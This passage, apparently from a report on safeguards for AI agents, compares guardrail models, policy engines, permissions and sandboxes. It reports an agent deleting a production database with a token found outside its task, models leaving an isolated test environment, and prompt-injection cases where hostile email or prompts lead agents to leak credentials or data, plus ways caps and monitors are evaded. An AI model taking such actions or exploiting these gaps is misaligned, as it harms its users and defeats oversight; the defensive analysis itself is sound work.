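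A guardrail model fails the test for an instruction-independent control, because some text can get it to approve a forbidden action. It can still make a breach much less likely. If an agent proposes a forbidden call once in 1,000 actions and the guardrail misses 5% of those calls, one gets through every 20,000 actions on average, provided the two kinds of failure are unrelated. During an attack they probably are related, because both models may read the same email, and an attacker can keep revising it until it works on both.

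A company could limit the guardrail's input to, for example, the user's request and the proposed call. An attacker's text could then reach the guardrail only through the call itself, such as in the wording of an outgoing message. But without the invoice, the guardrail cannot check whether 400 is the right amount to pay.

Some systems also don't let the judge make the final decision. JevAct returns a flagged booking change to the agent at most twice, then runs the next proposal without checking it. This is a sensible way to help an honest agent correct its mistakes, but it doesn't stop an agent that keeps proposing the same change.

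### Judging meaning: the personal data rule

The best argument for guardrail models is that some rules cannot be written any other way. One example is the company's rule against sending personal data to unapproved addresses. If the assistant emails a new conference venue to say that Maria needs a ground-floor room because of her operation, the email contains health information about an identifiable person, but no card number or date of birth that a fixed search could match. A language model can recognise the problem from the meaning of the sentence.

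JevAct offers some evidence that this kind of judgement helps agents complete tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 50% of the airline tasks were completed without checks and 57% when the judge answered questions about the conversation. Ordinary code that checked dates, amounts and other records helped more, with 68% completed using the code alone and 72% using both. The difference between 68% and 72% is two tasks out of 50 in a single trial, too few to establish that the judge helped once the code was in place.

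An off-the-shelf guardrail may also apply a different rule from the company's. Llama Guard 4's privacy category covers sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's "physical, digital, or financial security", and Maria's operation may not qualify. Task Adherence checks whether an action matches the user's request, so if an employee asks the assistant to send the customer list to an unapproved address, the call matches the request but still breaks the company's rule. Microsoft's separate control for personally identifiable information is closer to that rule, but it is in preview. Some guardrails accept the company's own definitions. *TRACE* (2026) lists NVIDIA's NemotronGuard as supporting user-defined categories and Llama Guard 4 as not supporting them. The company would still have to measure the guardrail's error rate on its own email. Lakera recommends first logging detections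 without blocking anything, then adjusting the thresholds to real traffic.

Only half of the rule needs a judge, because the harness can check whether an address is approved by looking it up in a list. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 harmless emails a day, 900 of them to approved addresses. If the harness checks the address first, the guardrail only has to read the other 100, and a 1% false-block rate holds up one harmless email a day instead of ten. The guardrail can still miss a harmful email to an unapproved address, and an attacker's address will be unapproved. The company could instead hold every email to an unapproved address. The limit would then no longer depend on how a model reads the text, but 100 harmless emails a day would be delayed.

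## Fixed rules checked before each action

A policy engine checks each proposed action against written rules, such as a list of approved addresses or a limit on payments. Applying these rules takes no judgement, and the same rules and facts always produce the same decision.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the assistant has read the printing firm's invoice and proposes a transfer of 400. A typical engine then goes through five steps:

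1. It intercepts the tool call before any other software runs it.
2. It reads the tool's name, the arguments (here the recipient and the amount) and the identity of the employee for whom the agent is working.
3. It evaluates the rules against these facts and, in some engines, against a record of earlier calls.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it until a person decides.
5. It records the call and the decision.

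If the engine blocks the call, the harness normally passes the reason back to the model, which can then propose something else.

Some of the facts in the second step are more reliable than others. According to *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, details about the user come from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model writes the arguments itself. A rule can still rely on the amount, because the bank will pay the same amount that the engine checked, but not on an argument such as "purpose: refund", which is only the model's description of the payment.

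An engine also needs a default for calls that no rule mentions. If the company connects a tool for opening bank accounts and nobody writes a rule about it, an engine with default deny blocks every use of the tool, while one with default allow lets the assistant open accounts freely. Failing closed, which means blocking calls when the check itself breaks, is a separate property. An engine with default deny can still let calls through when its own code crashes.

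### Three payments under a daily cap

The company caps payments to any one recipient at 1,000 a day. One day the assistant proposes payments of 600, 300 and 200 to the same supplier.

| Payment | Check on the single call | Supplier's total if paid | Check on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Allowed | 600 | Allowed |
| 300 | Allowed | 900 | Allowed |
| 200 | Allowed | 1,100 | Blocked |

A check that uses only the current call compares each payment with 1,000 and allows all three. This enforces a different rule, that no single payment may exceed 1,000. To enforce the daily cap, the engine has to store how much the supplier has already received that day. It then blocks the payment of 200, though it would still allow one of 100.

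The engine also has to add each payment to the total at the right time, because an agent can propose several at once. If the engine counts a payment only after the bank confirms it, each proposal is checked against a total that leaves out the others, so all of them can pass even if together they exceed the cap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers with a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up the tool's responses allows all three, while a rule that differs by one word and adds up the requests denies the third. Counting requests has a smaller drawback, which is that a payment the bank later rejects can still use up part of the cap.

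Now suppose the assistant sends 600 to one account, and 300 and 200 to another. The totals are 600 and 500, so the engine correctly allows all three payments. But if the company introduced the cap to limit what a fraudster could take in a day, the cap fails when one fraudster controls both accounts, because that person receives 1,100 without the assistant breaking the rule.

A second cap on the total across all recipients would stop this, but it would also delay ordinary bills on days when several fall due. Alternatively, the company could allow transfers only to suppliers that a person has approved. Either rule is easy to enforce, but choosing between them requires knowing what the cap is for, which is not among the engine's inputs.

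### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its policy engine became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway, a server that stands between the agent and its tools, and the gateway asks the engine for a decision before passing anything on. Administrators can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access control. A simplified rule for the payments example would look like this:

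```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when {
  principal.hasTag("department") &&
  principal.getTag("department") == "finance" &&
  context.input.amount <= 1000
};
```

The first line gives the type of action, and the conditions after "when" require the user to work in finance and the amount to be at most 1,000. Rules can also begin with "forbid", and Cedar blocks a call if any forbid rule matches it, even if a permit rule matches too. Otherwise, a single matching permit rule allows the call. If no rule matches, Cedar blocks the call, so an engine with no rules denies everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* confirms. The gateway also leaves any tool that the rules would always deny out of the agent's list, so the model never receives a description of it.

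Administrators can first run the engine in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. This helps them find bad rules before those rules interrupt anyone's work, but the engine blocks nothing until they turn on enforcement.

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so software can analyse a set of rules mathematically. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each looks reasonable, but the second blocks every refund that the first was meant to permit. The analysis finds such conflicts before the rules take effect. It can also show that a change to a rule permits more than before, which is easy to miss when the change adds a condition to an exception.

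This analysis cannot show that a rule matches what its author wanted. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an example requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the rule beneath it permits only amounts below $500. The rule would block a refund of exactly $500, and the analysis would not flag the error because the rule contains no contradiction.

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it cannot express a daily cap on its own. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that accepts all existing Cedar rules and adds conditions on what the agent did earlier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that closely resembles the payments example. The rule adds up an agent's recent transfers, including the proposed one, and blocks the transfer that brings the total to 3,000, so a third transfer of 1,000 fails. To cap transfers to each recipient, the company would add a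 condition that the earlier transfers went to the same account.

The cap would still cover only one session, which is a series of requests that share an identifier. The calling software supplies that identifier, and a new one resets the total to zero. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a caller who can choose the identifier. The limit can still constrain the model if the harness sets the identifier and the model cannot change it.

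An AWS tutorial, republished as HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), adds that the service keeps a separate history for each user. Two employees' assistants could therefore each pay the same supplier 1,000. Conditions can look back at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, and adding or updating one of these rules ends all open sessions. A company that lowers its cap at noon would erase the morning's totals. The payment service is a better place to keep the total, because every transfer reaches it, whichever employee, session or tool started it.

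Dogwood also gives up some of Cedar's main advantage, since the analysis tools don't support conditions on history. The AWS tutorial shows why that matters. It sets out seven rules for a private banking agent, and at least two of the rules printed in it do not do what the surrounding text describes:

- One rule should remove the agent's right to trade after 15 minutes without contact with a human adviser. As printed, it permits trades unless there has been contact within the last 15 minutes, which is the reverse.
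- Another should cap trades at $60,000 per session, but it adds up a cost field on requests for market prices and ignores the trades.

Several of the seven rules are also separate permits for the same trading action. Since one matching permit is enough to allow an action, an engine that applied these rules consistently could still allow a trade that had a fresh price quote but exceeded the spending cap. To make all the conditions apply together, the author would have to combine them in one permit or write the limits as forbid rules, as AWS's reference documentation does for its spending cap.

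The engine is designed to check only calls that go through the gateway, so it would miss a payment made with a separate browser tool. Rules about history cover even less, because they do not control requests between a gateway and an agent program in a different AWS account or region. If requests pass through other infrastructure on the way, the company has to add code that forwards the token linking them to the session.

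### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft announced its toolkit on 2 April 2026 and released it as open source under the MIT licence (Microsoft (2026)). It is still a public preview, so its features may change. Unlike AgentCore's gateway, which is a separate server, the toolkit is a library that developers add to the agent's own software. It attaches to popular frameworks for building agents, at the points where they run tools. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* lists LangChain, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit among them.

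The toolkit checks tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents. Developers can write rules in the policy languages Cedar and Rego or as plain lists of settings, and the engine allows each call, denies it or requires approval. Microsoft also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and inspects what tools return. Because these scans have to recognise suspicious content, they can miss some of it, unlike a rule that compares two numbers. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, evaluating the rules takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. Agents that exchange messages across a network need 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction, mostly to verify each other's identity.

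The same document describes a serious risk in the default settings, which allow every action if the evaluator has no rules loaded. A developer can install the toolkit, forget the rule files and still see the status "governed" on the dashboard. However, if an error occurs while the engine is evaluating a rule, it blocks the action. Microsoft recommends that live systems use a strict mode that requires an explicit rule for every permitted action.

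Defaults can change again when another project adapts the toolkit. The documentation for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, describes an adapter that denies any call that matches no rule. If an error occurs, the adapter can stop with an error message, deny the call or let it proceed, depending on a setting. A company that wants the check to fail closed has to confirm that nobody has chosen the third option. The adapter counts calls to each tool, so a rule can stop an agent after five emails, but this count doesn't track how much money the agent has spent. For the payments example, the company would have to supply the running total itself, and the adapter lets it add that total to the facts that the rules use.

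The toolkit runs inside the application, so it does not control what programs do at the operating-system level, where monitors such as Tether work. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, notes that the project's documentation advises running agents in separate containers, which isolate programs from one another.

The toolkit also checks each call separately. In Microsoft's example, the rules let an agent read a database and post messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel without breaking either rule. In April 2026 Microsoft listed rules about sequences of calls as planned work. Dogwood can already express some of these, such as forbidding all outside messages once the agent has opened the customer list. But that rule depends only on the order of calls, so it would also block messages unrelated to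 the list.

### Following information between calls

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a research system that is meant to make this distinction by tracking what may have influenced each action. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, and links each one to the earlier points it may depend on. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for databases, which lets a rule follow these links back through any number of steps.

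Suppose the assistant reads the printing firm's email, opens the customer list and proposes an email to an outside address. FORGE intercepts the outgoing email and traces its links back to both an outsider's text and a sensitive file. A rule against that combination blocks the email. If the assistant had opened only a public price list, the same rule would have allowed the email. The decision doesn't depend on recognising a malicious sentence in the invoice.

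If the links are complete, FORGE misses no dependence. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a prompt led a model to write something, so FORGE treats each output as depending on the whole prompt. When one agent handles a long conversation, a single outside email can therefore affect the status of every later action. Separate agents that have not exchanged messages keep separate histories.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that any action their rules deny will not run, on two conditions. FORGE must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it gives to the rules must be accurate. The guarantee follows almost directly from the design if both conditions hold, so a company's main work is to make sure they do. The first condition can fail when an agent's code opens a raw network connection, which FORGE does not monitor. The second fails if a tool labels a confidential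 file as public, because the rules will then treat it as public.

In one experiment, several agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before searching a US database of drug labels for possible side effects. When this rule was only in the prompt, they made 40 unauthorised searches in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because each blocked agent requested approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it.

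Rules against prompt injection had greater drawbacks. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain hostile instructions. In all four setups below, the agent ran on GPT-4o and received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
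|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the tools the task needs | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE: no consequential action after reading outside text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE: rules on the source of each action and argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strictest rules prevent the agent from completing more than half of its ordinary tasks. The payments example shows why, since the assistant has to read an outsider's invoice before paying it. The rules in the last row can allow the payment because they check whether the user requested this kind of action and whether the recipient came from an acceptable source, but they still prevent about a quarter of ordinary tasks. A company whose agents face few attacks might reasonably prefer the rules in the second row, while one whose agents could send out medical records might accept the lost tasks in the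 fourth.

The attack rates in the last two rows slightly overstate the danger. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent proposes the attacker's action, even if FORGE blocks it. Without those cases, the rates were 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successes affected only the agent's closing message to the user, which FORGE was not checking in this test.

### When blocking an action improves the result

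Blocking an agent's actions does not always reduce the amount of work it completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) examines airline customer service in τ²-bench, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent talks to a customer and changes records. The agent has a written policy, but the airline's tools run any well-formed request, including one to cancel a ticket that nobody may cancel under the policy. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a wrong cancellation fails the whole task. In 78% of the observed failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

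They added four checks in ordinary code, which they call gates. Before a change to the records, each gate reads the current database and compares the proposed change with one rule:

- The booking must qualify for cancellation, given its fare, timing, insurance and any flights already taken.
- The baggage change must match the passenger's allowance.
- The number of passengers must stay the same.
- The agent must have read the record before changing it.

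If a gate objects, the change does not run and the agent receives the reason.

The agent's success rate with GPT-4o mini, an older, cheap model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% across 50 tasks with five attempts each. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new attempts per task and got almost the same increase, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five of the original attempts, up from 8%.

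Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked an action, as expected if the blocks caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. With GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, agents with gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 for those without. The gate checked the booking's real details, so the false information didn't affect the result.

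Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the same airline tasks, with their own translation of the policy into rules, which allows a comparison.

| Study | Agent's model | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
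| Palumbo and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |

The two studies used different simulated customers, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat their GPT-5.2 test. Even so, two groups with different rules and software both found that GPT-5.2 gained at least ten percentage points. JevAct's checks, written in ordinary code, had also helped an agent on airline tasks. Gemini, which did best without checks, gained nothing. All of these models are at least a generation old, so current ones may break the rules less often and gain less.

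The benefit also depends on what the tools already refuse. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools refuse many forbidden changes, and FORGE raised average success only from 86.3% to 87.4%. Reddy and colleagues tried a set of retail gates on eight tasks and saw success fall from 62.5% to 57.8%. That difference could be chance, though a bug in one rule probably contributed. If a company controls its tools' code, putting the rule inside the tool may be simpler than adding an engine in front of it.

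The size of the gains warrants some caution. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the policy and then tested them on the same 50 tasks, rather than on tasks they had set aside. They did not test whether a strongly worded reminder of the four rules would have worked as well. Part of the improvement may also come from the explanation that a blocked agent receives. A working gate still stops the forbidden cancellation every time.

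### Wrong blocks, missing rules and other routes

If a fixed rule is wrong, it repeats the same mistake every time it applies. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation gate blocked 161 changes, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42, only 2 of them correctly. When the researchers tested five gates together, removing the cancellation gate lowered success, but removing any one of the others raised it by three to six points. A company that measured only the combined effect of its rules would not have noticed that some were doing harm.

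False blocks are especially likely when fixed rules try to recognise dangerous content. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe an open-source tool of the same name that searches the arguments of each call for 22 patterns, such as credit card numbers or signs of a database attack. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and adds a signed entry to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The typical delay is 8.3 milliseconds. AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks in a test set, but the researchers compiled the set themselves from known techniques, so the result is weak evidence that the tool would stop new ones.

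AEGIS wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), slightly more than the 1% assumed for the guardrail model in the earlier example, but its errors are easier to correct. All six were legitimate database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. An administrator can fix all of these errors at once by adding an exception for a tool that needs such queries, although the exception may also let through an attack of the same form. A guardrail model's mistakes rarely have a single cause that anyone can find and edit.

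Even a correct rule interrupts legitimate work. If the printing firm sends a genuine invoice for 1,200, the cap blocks it, and the company needs some other way to pay. Without one, staff will probably raise the cap until it no longer interrupts their work, and it will then protect very little. The agent may also respond poorly to a block. In one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept hitting the gate's rejection instead of finding a permitted solution, and it failed all five attempts.

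Deciding what to do when a check breaks involves a similar trade-off. Reddy and colleagues let a change go ahead if the gate's code crashed, so that a bug in a gate would not block legitimate work. That is sensible in an experiment on simulated bookings, but with payments, anyone who can crash the check can bypass it. A payment should therefore wait until somebody has repaired the check.

Default deny protects a company that forgets to write a rule for a tool, but it helps much less when the rule for a permitted tool lacks a condition. Suppose the transfer tool accepts a currency as well as an amount, but whoever wrote the cap considered only pounds. The engine compares the number with 1,000 and ignores the currency, so it allows a transfer of 1,000 Kuwaiti dinars, worth far more than £1,000. FORGE has the same limitation. Its rules must exist before the agent starts work, and Palumbo and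 colleagues exclude any harm the rules permit from their guarantee.

None of these engines can check every action on its own. AEGIS, for example, misses calls made outside the software it has modified. An assistant that can write and run its own programs could log in to the bank's website with a saved password and pay any amount the account allows. To prevent that, the company has to take away the password, block the connection to the bank or have the bank enforce the cap.

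## Permissions and isolation: limiting what an agent can reach

Permissions decide what a program can do with a credential, which is a password, key or token that the program presents to prove that it may act. Isolation decides which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The bank uses permissions when it limits what the assistant's saved password allows. The company uses isolation when it runs the assistant's programs where they can reach neither the bank's website nor the file that contains the password. The bank enforces the permissions, so they hold wherever the assistant runs, but anyone who copies the password gets the same access. Isolation takes effect on the computer where the assistant works. It can keep the password out of reach, but it has no effect on a payment tool that runs somewhere else.

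### Least privilege and borrowed credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. This limits the damage mistakes can do, but doesn't make them less likely. The payments assistant needs to read invoices and transfer up to 1,000 a day to each approved supplier, but not to add suppliers, close accounts or open the payroll.

Agents that borrow a person's credentials get far more access than their task requires. An agent that runs without isolation on an employee's laptop can normally use any file or saved login that the employee can. The employee has wide access because they do many tasks and the company trusts their judgement about when to use it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test in February 2026 in which an employee unknowingly gave a malicious prompt to the programming agent Claude Code. The agent sent the employee's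 cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts.

An agent that logs in as an employee is also harder to cut off, because the company can't withdraw its access without locking the employee out. The bank's records don't show which of them made a payment, either. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials outside the agent's environment and gives that environment a token with reduced access for each session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and thinks the answer may be a mix.

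Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without its legitimate access gets it to misuse that access. Suppose a contractor asks the payments assistant for the payroll figures. If the assistant has its own login to the payroll system, the request is valid, so the system answers it and the contractor reads figures they could not have opened themselves. The company can prevent this by making the payroll system apply the contractor's permissions instead of the assistant's. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* treats inheriting a subset of a person's permissions as the simplest arrangement for an agent that works on that person's behalf.

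Inherited permissions don't help when an outsider instructs an agent that is working for an insider. If the printing firm's email contains an instruction to forward the customer list, both systems accept the assistant's requests, because the employee it works for may open the list and send email. The company has to limit the assistant's credential to what the task requires. If its token lets it read invoices and make transfers but not open the customer list, it cannot forward the list, whatever instructions the email contains.

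### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Most of the public information about the session comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

By Crane's account, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request. The volume contained the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups stored with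 the volume, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy.

Abdelwahab, in a post for Railway titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, without being instructed to delete a database. The nine-second figure and the details of the task come only from Crane.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after 23 April, and calls the next morning Saturday. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The error may come from Crane's post, which has that date as it appears in Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from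 Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* also dates the deletion a day late.

Crane's post quotes two rules from the explanation the agent wrote after it deleted a storage volume. One was never to guess, and the other prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the deletion went against the second rule's purpose but did not break its wording. The report in the AI Incident Database leaves out the word "git", which makes the rule look broader than it was. Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's project rules, but his post does not reproduce either in full.

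The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but as in the Replit case, the agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action.

Crane says he created the token to add and remove web domains, and that nothing warned him it could also delete storage. Abdelwahab agrees that the token had the widest access possible and that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice of access level obvious. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by action, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for one workspace, one project or one environment within a project.

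A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But a company's web domains usually point to its live service, so a token for managing those domains would probably have needed access to production. Apart from a login scheme for outside apps, Abdelwahab describes no way to restrict a token to particular actions. Least privilege requires limiting both where a credential works and what it can do there, and Railway's ordinary tokens seem to have offered only the first limit.

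Many accounts of the case end with the loss of three months of data because they predate the recovery. Crane restored the old backup and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data, 6abc reports. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the customer got "all their data" back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the recovery as apparently complete. The publication had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

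Before the PocketOS case, Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer whose volume had been deleted on 13 April that deletions requested this way were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to these deletions, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would review how it presents the different tokens.

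Like Replit's separation of databases, the delay works regardless of why an agent deletes something. But Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" holds only for volume deletion. An agent that can log in to the database can still erase every record with ordinary database commands.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

A coding agent needs to run programs, and nobody can list in advance every program it might write. A sandbox limits them all at once. Programs normally open files and network connections through the operating system, which can restrict a program and everything it starts. If the agent writes a script that tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system blocks it, even if the tool call only mentioned running a script.

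Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of three products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session, and none on the user's computer |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | Files for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default |
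| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has shared and approved network addresses |

Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. With the same settings, the agent at PocketOS could still have read the file containing the token, but its request to Railway would have failed unless somebody had allowed connections to Railway for other work.

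The sandbox also allows exceptions by design. A process outside it decides whether the restrictions apply to each command, so a misleading prompt or a careless approval can let a command run without them. Anthropic thought this unsuitable for Cowork, whose users often can't judge a command, so it put Cowork in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. At first the whole agent ran there, and no process outside had the authority to grant an exception. Users can share a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deleting.

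This stronger isolation caused practical problems. Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the main loop out of the virtual machine and left only the code that the agent runs inside it. Anthropic also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine's limits do not cover those tools, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow. The isolation also prevents a company's security software from seeing what the agent is doing inside the virtual machine.

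A company that buys a sandbox usually has to trust that it works well. Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxing products thoroughly, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software worked, but the parts it had built itself failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models left a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet.

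### One gateway as the only way out

The payments assistant needs a network to reach the bank. Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, proposes running each agent session in an isolated environment, with network rules that let it send data only to a gateway, which he calls "the singular hole in the box". The gateway provides the tools, and a policy engine there checks each tool call.

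In this design, if the assistant writes a script that contacts the bank's website, the network drops the connection. The policy engine in Amazon's AgentCore would miss that connection on its own, so the network block brings the design much closer to complete mediation.

The gateway is also a good place to keep credentials. If the gateway adds the bank's token to each request after approving it, the token never enters the agent's environment. Anthropic notes that an agent cannot leak credentials that never enter its sandbox, whether an attacker, a user or the model itself would have caused the leak.

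Brooker describes a shop that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. If the gateway enforces that rule, the shop can calculate the most it could lose to wrong refunds without predicting what an attacker might write. The rule printed in his post allows refunds below 500 without checking the purchase price or earlier refunds, so the shop would have to supply those facts for its calculation to hold.

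The design also depends on what lies beyond the gateway. An outside researcher found that data could leave Cowork through an address on its approved list, and Anthropic has since tightened the check. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function available there. For example, a company that approves a file-sharing service so that the assistant can download invoices has also approved uploads, unless the gateway distinguishes between the two. Brooker notes that the tools must not be open to misuse on someone else's behalf, though he thinks most cloud services already assume that their clients may be hostile.

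### ActPlane: rules in the operating system

Ordinary sandboxes control access to files and networks, but many rules concern the order of events or the movement of data. For example, a software team may want an agent to commit code (save it to the project's official history) only after the tests have passed. A sandbox that only allows or forbids the commit program cannot enforce this rule. A check on tool calls can, but it misses commits made inside a script.

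*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces such rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It monitors programs as they start, open files and connect to networks, and uses labels to track where information goes. For instance, a program that reads a file of passwords gets a label, which passes to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A rule can then stop any program with that label from connecting to an outside address.

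Each ActPlane rule either refuses an operation before it happens, ends the program that performed it, or only notifies the agent. Ending the program happens after the operation, so it can prevent further steps but may be too late to stop the first. ActPlane also returns an explanation, such as that the agent must run the tests before committing. Rules loaded before the agent starts are fixed. The agent can add stricter rules but cannot weaken the ones it inherits.

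Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules from real software projects and had a model generate five recorded sessions for each rule, two that followed it and three that broke it. In the violations, the forbidden action occurred directly through a tool call, inside a script, or behind a harmless-looking command. An agent continued from each recording, and a language model judged whether the outcome complied with the rule.

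| Control | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly interrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judging tool calls | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns in tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| Tracking of information between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane did best, with the right outcome in 75.8% of sessions, compared with 45% to 54% for the others. Its advantage came mainly in sessions with scripts and hidden actions, which the checks on tool calls often missed. But it interrupted almost a quarter of the compliant sessions, which would be hard to accept in daily work.

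Without explanations, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations (75% instead of 77%), but the agent rarely complied afterwards. Much of the improvement therefore came from the agent's willingness to correct itself rather than from the kernel stopping its actions. A hostile agent might ignore the explanations, and then only the rules that block or end a program would constrain it.

Most of the errors came from the rules, which a language model had translated from the projects' written instructions. Some rules were too narrow and missed violations, while others were too broad and caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interruptions. When the researchers showed the model the 28 failures and let it revise the rules once, the new rules handled 26 of them correctly. Because the researchers reran the same cases, this result shows that people can repair faulty rules after a failure, but not that the revised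 rules would catch new violations.

A second experiment used 361 office tasks that could be completed only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or wiping a system's settings. Before the agent began each task, a model wrote rules based on the task description. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. The descriptions often named the dangerous files or commands, which probably made the rules easier to write than rules against unexpected harm.

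The 28 remaining cases show the limits of the approach. In some, the harm was in a message or the contents of a file, which ActPlane does not check. In others, the agent changed records inside a separate service, such as a database, where ActPlane did not monitor events. ActPlane also assumes that the kernel is secure, and a rule that names one program does not cover a different program that does the same thing.

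The restrictions add little delay. ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded, and slowed a much heavier test, compiling the Linux kernel, by less than 8.4% with 100 rules.

### Tether: trying an action before it counts

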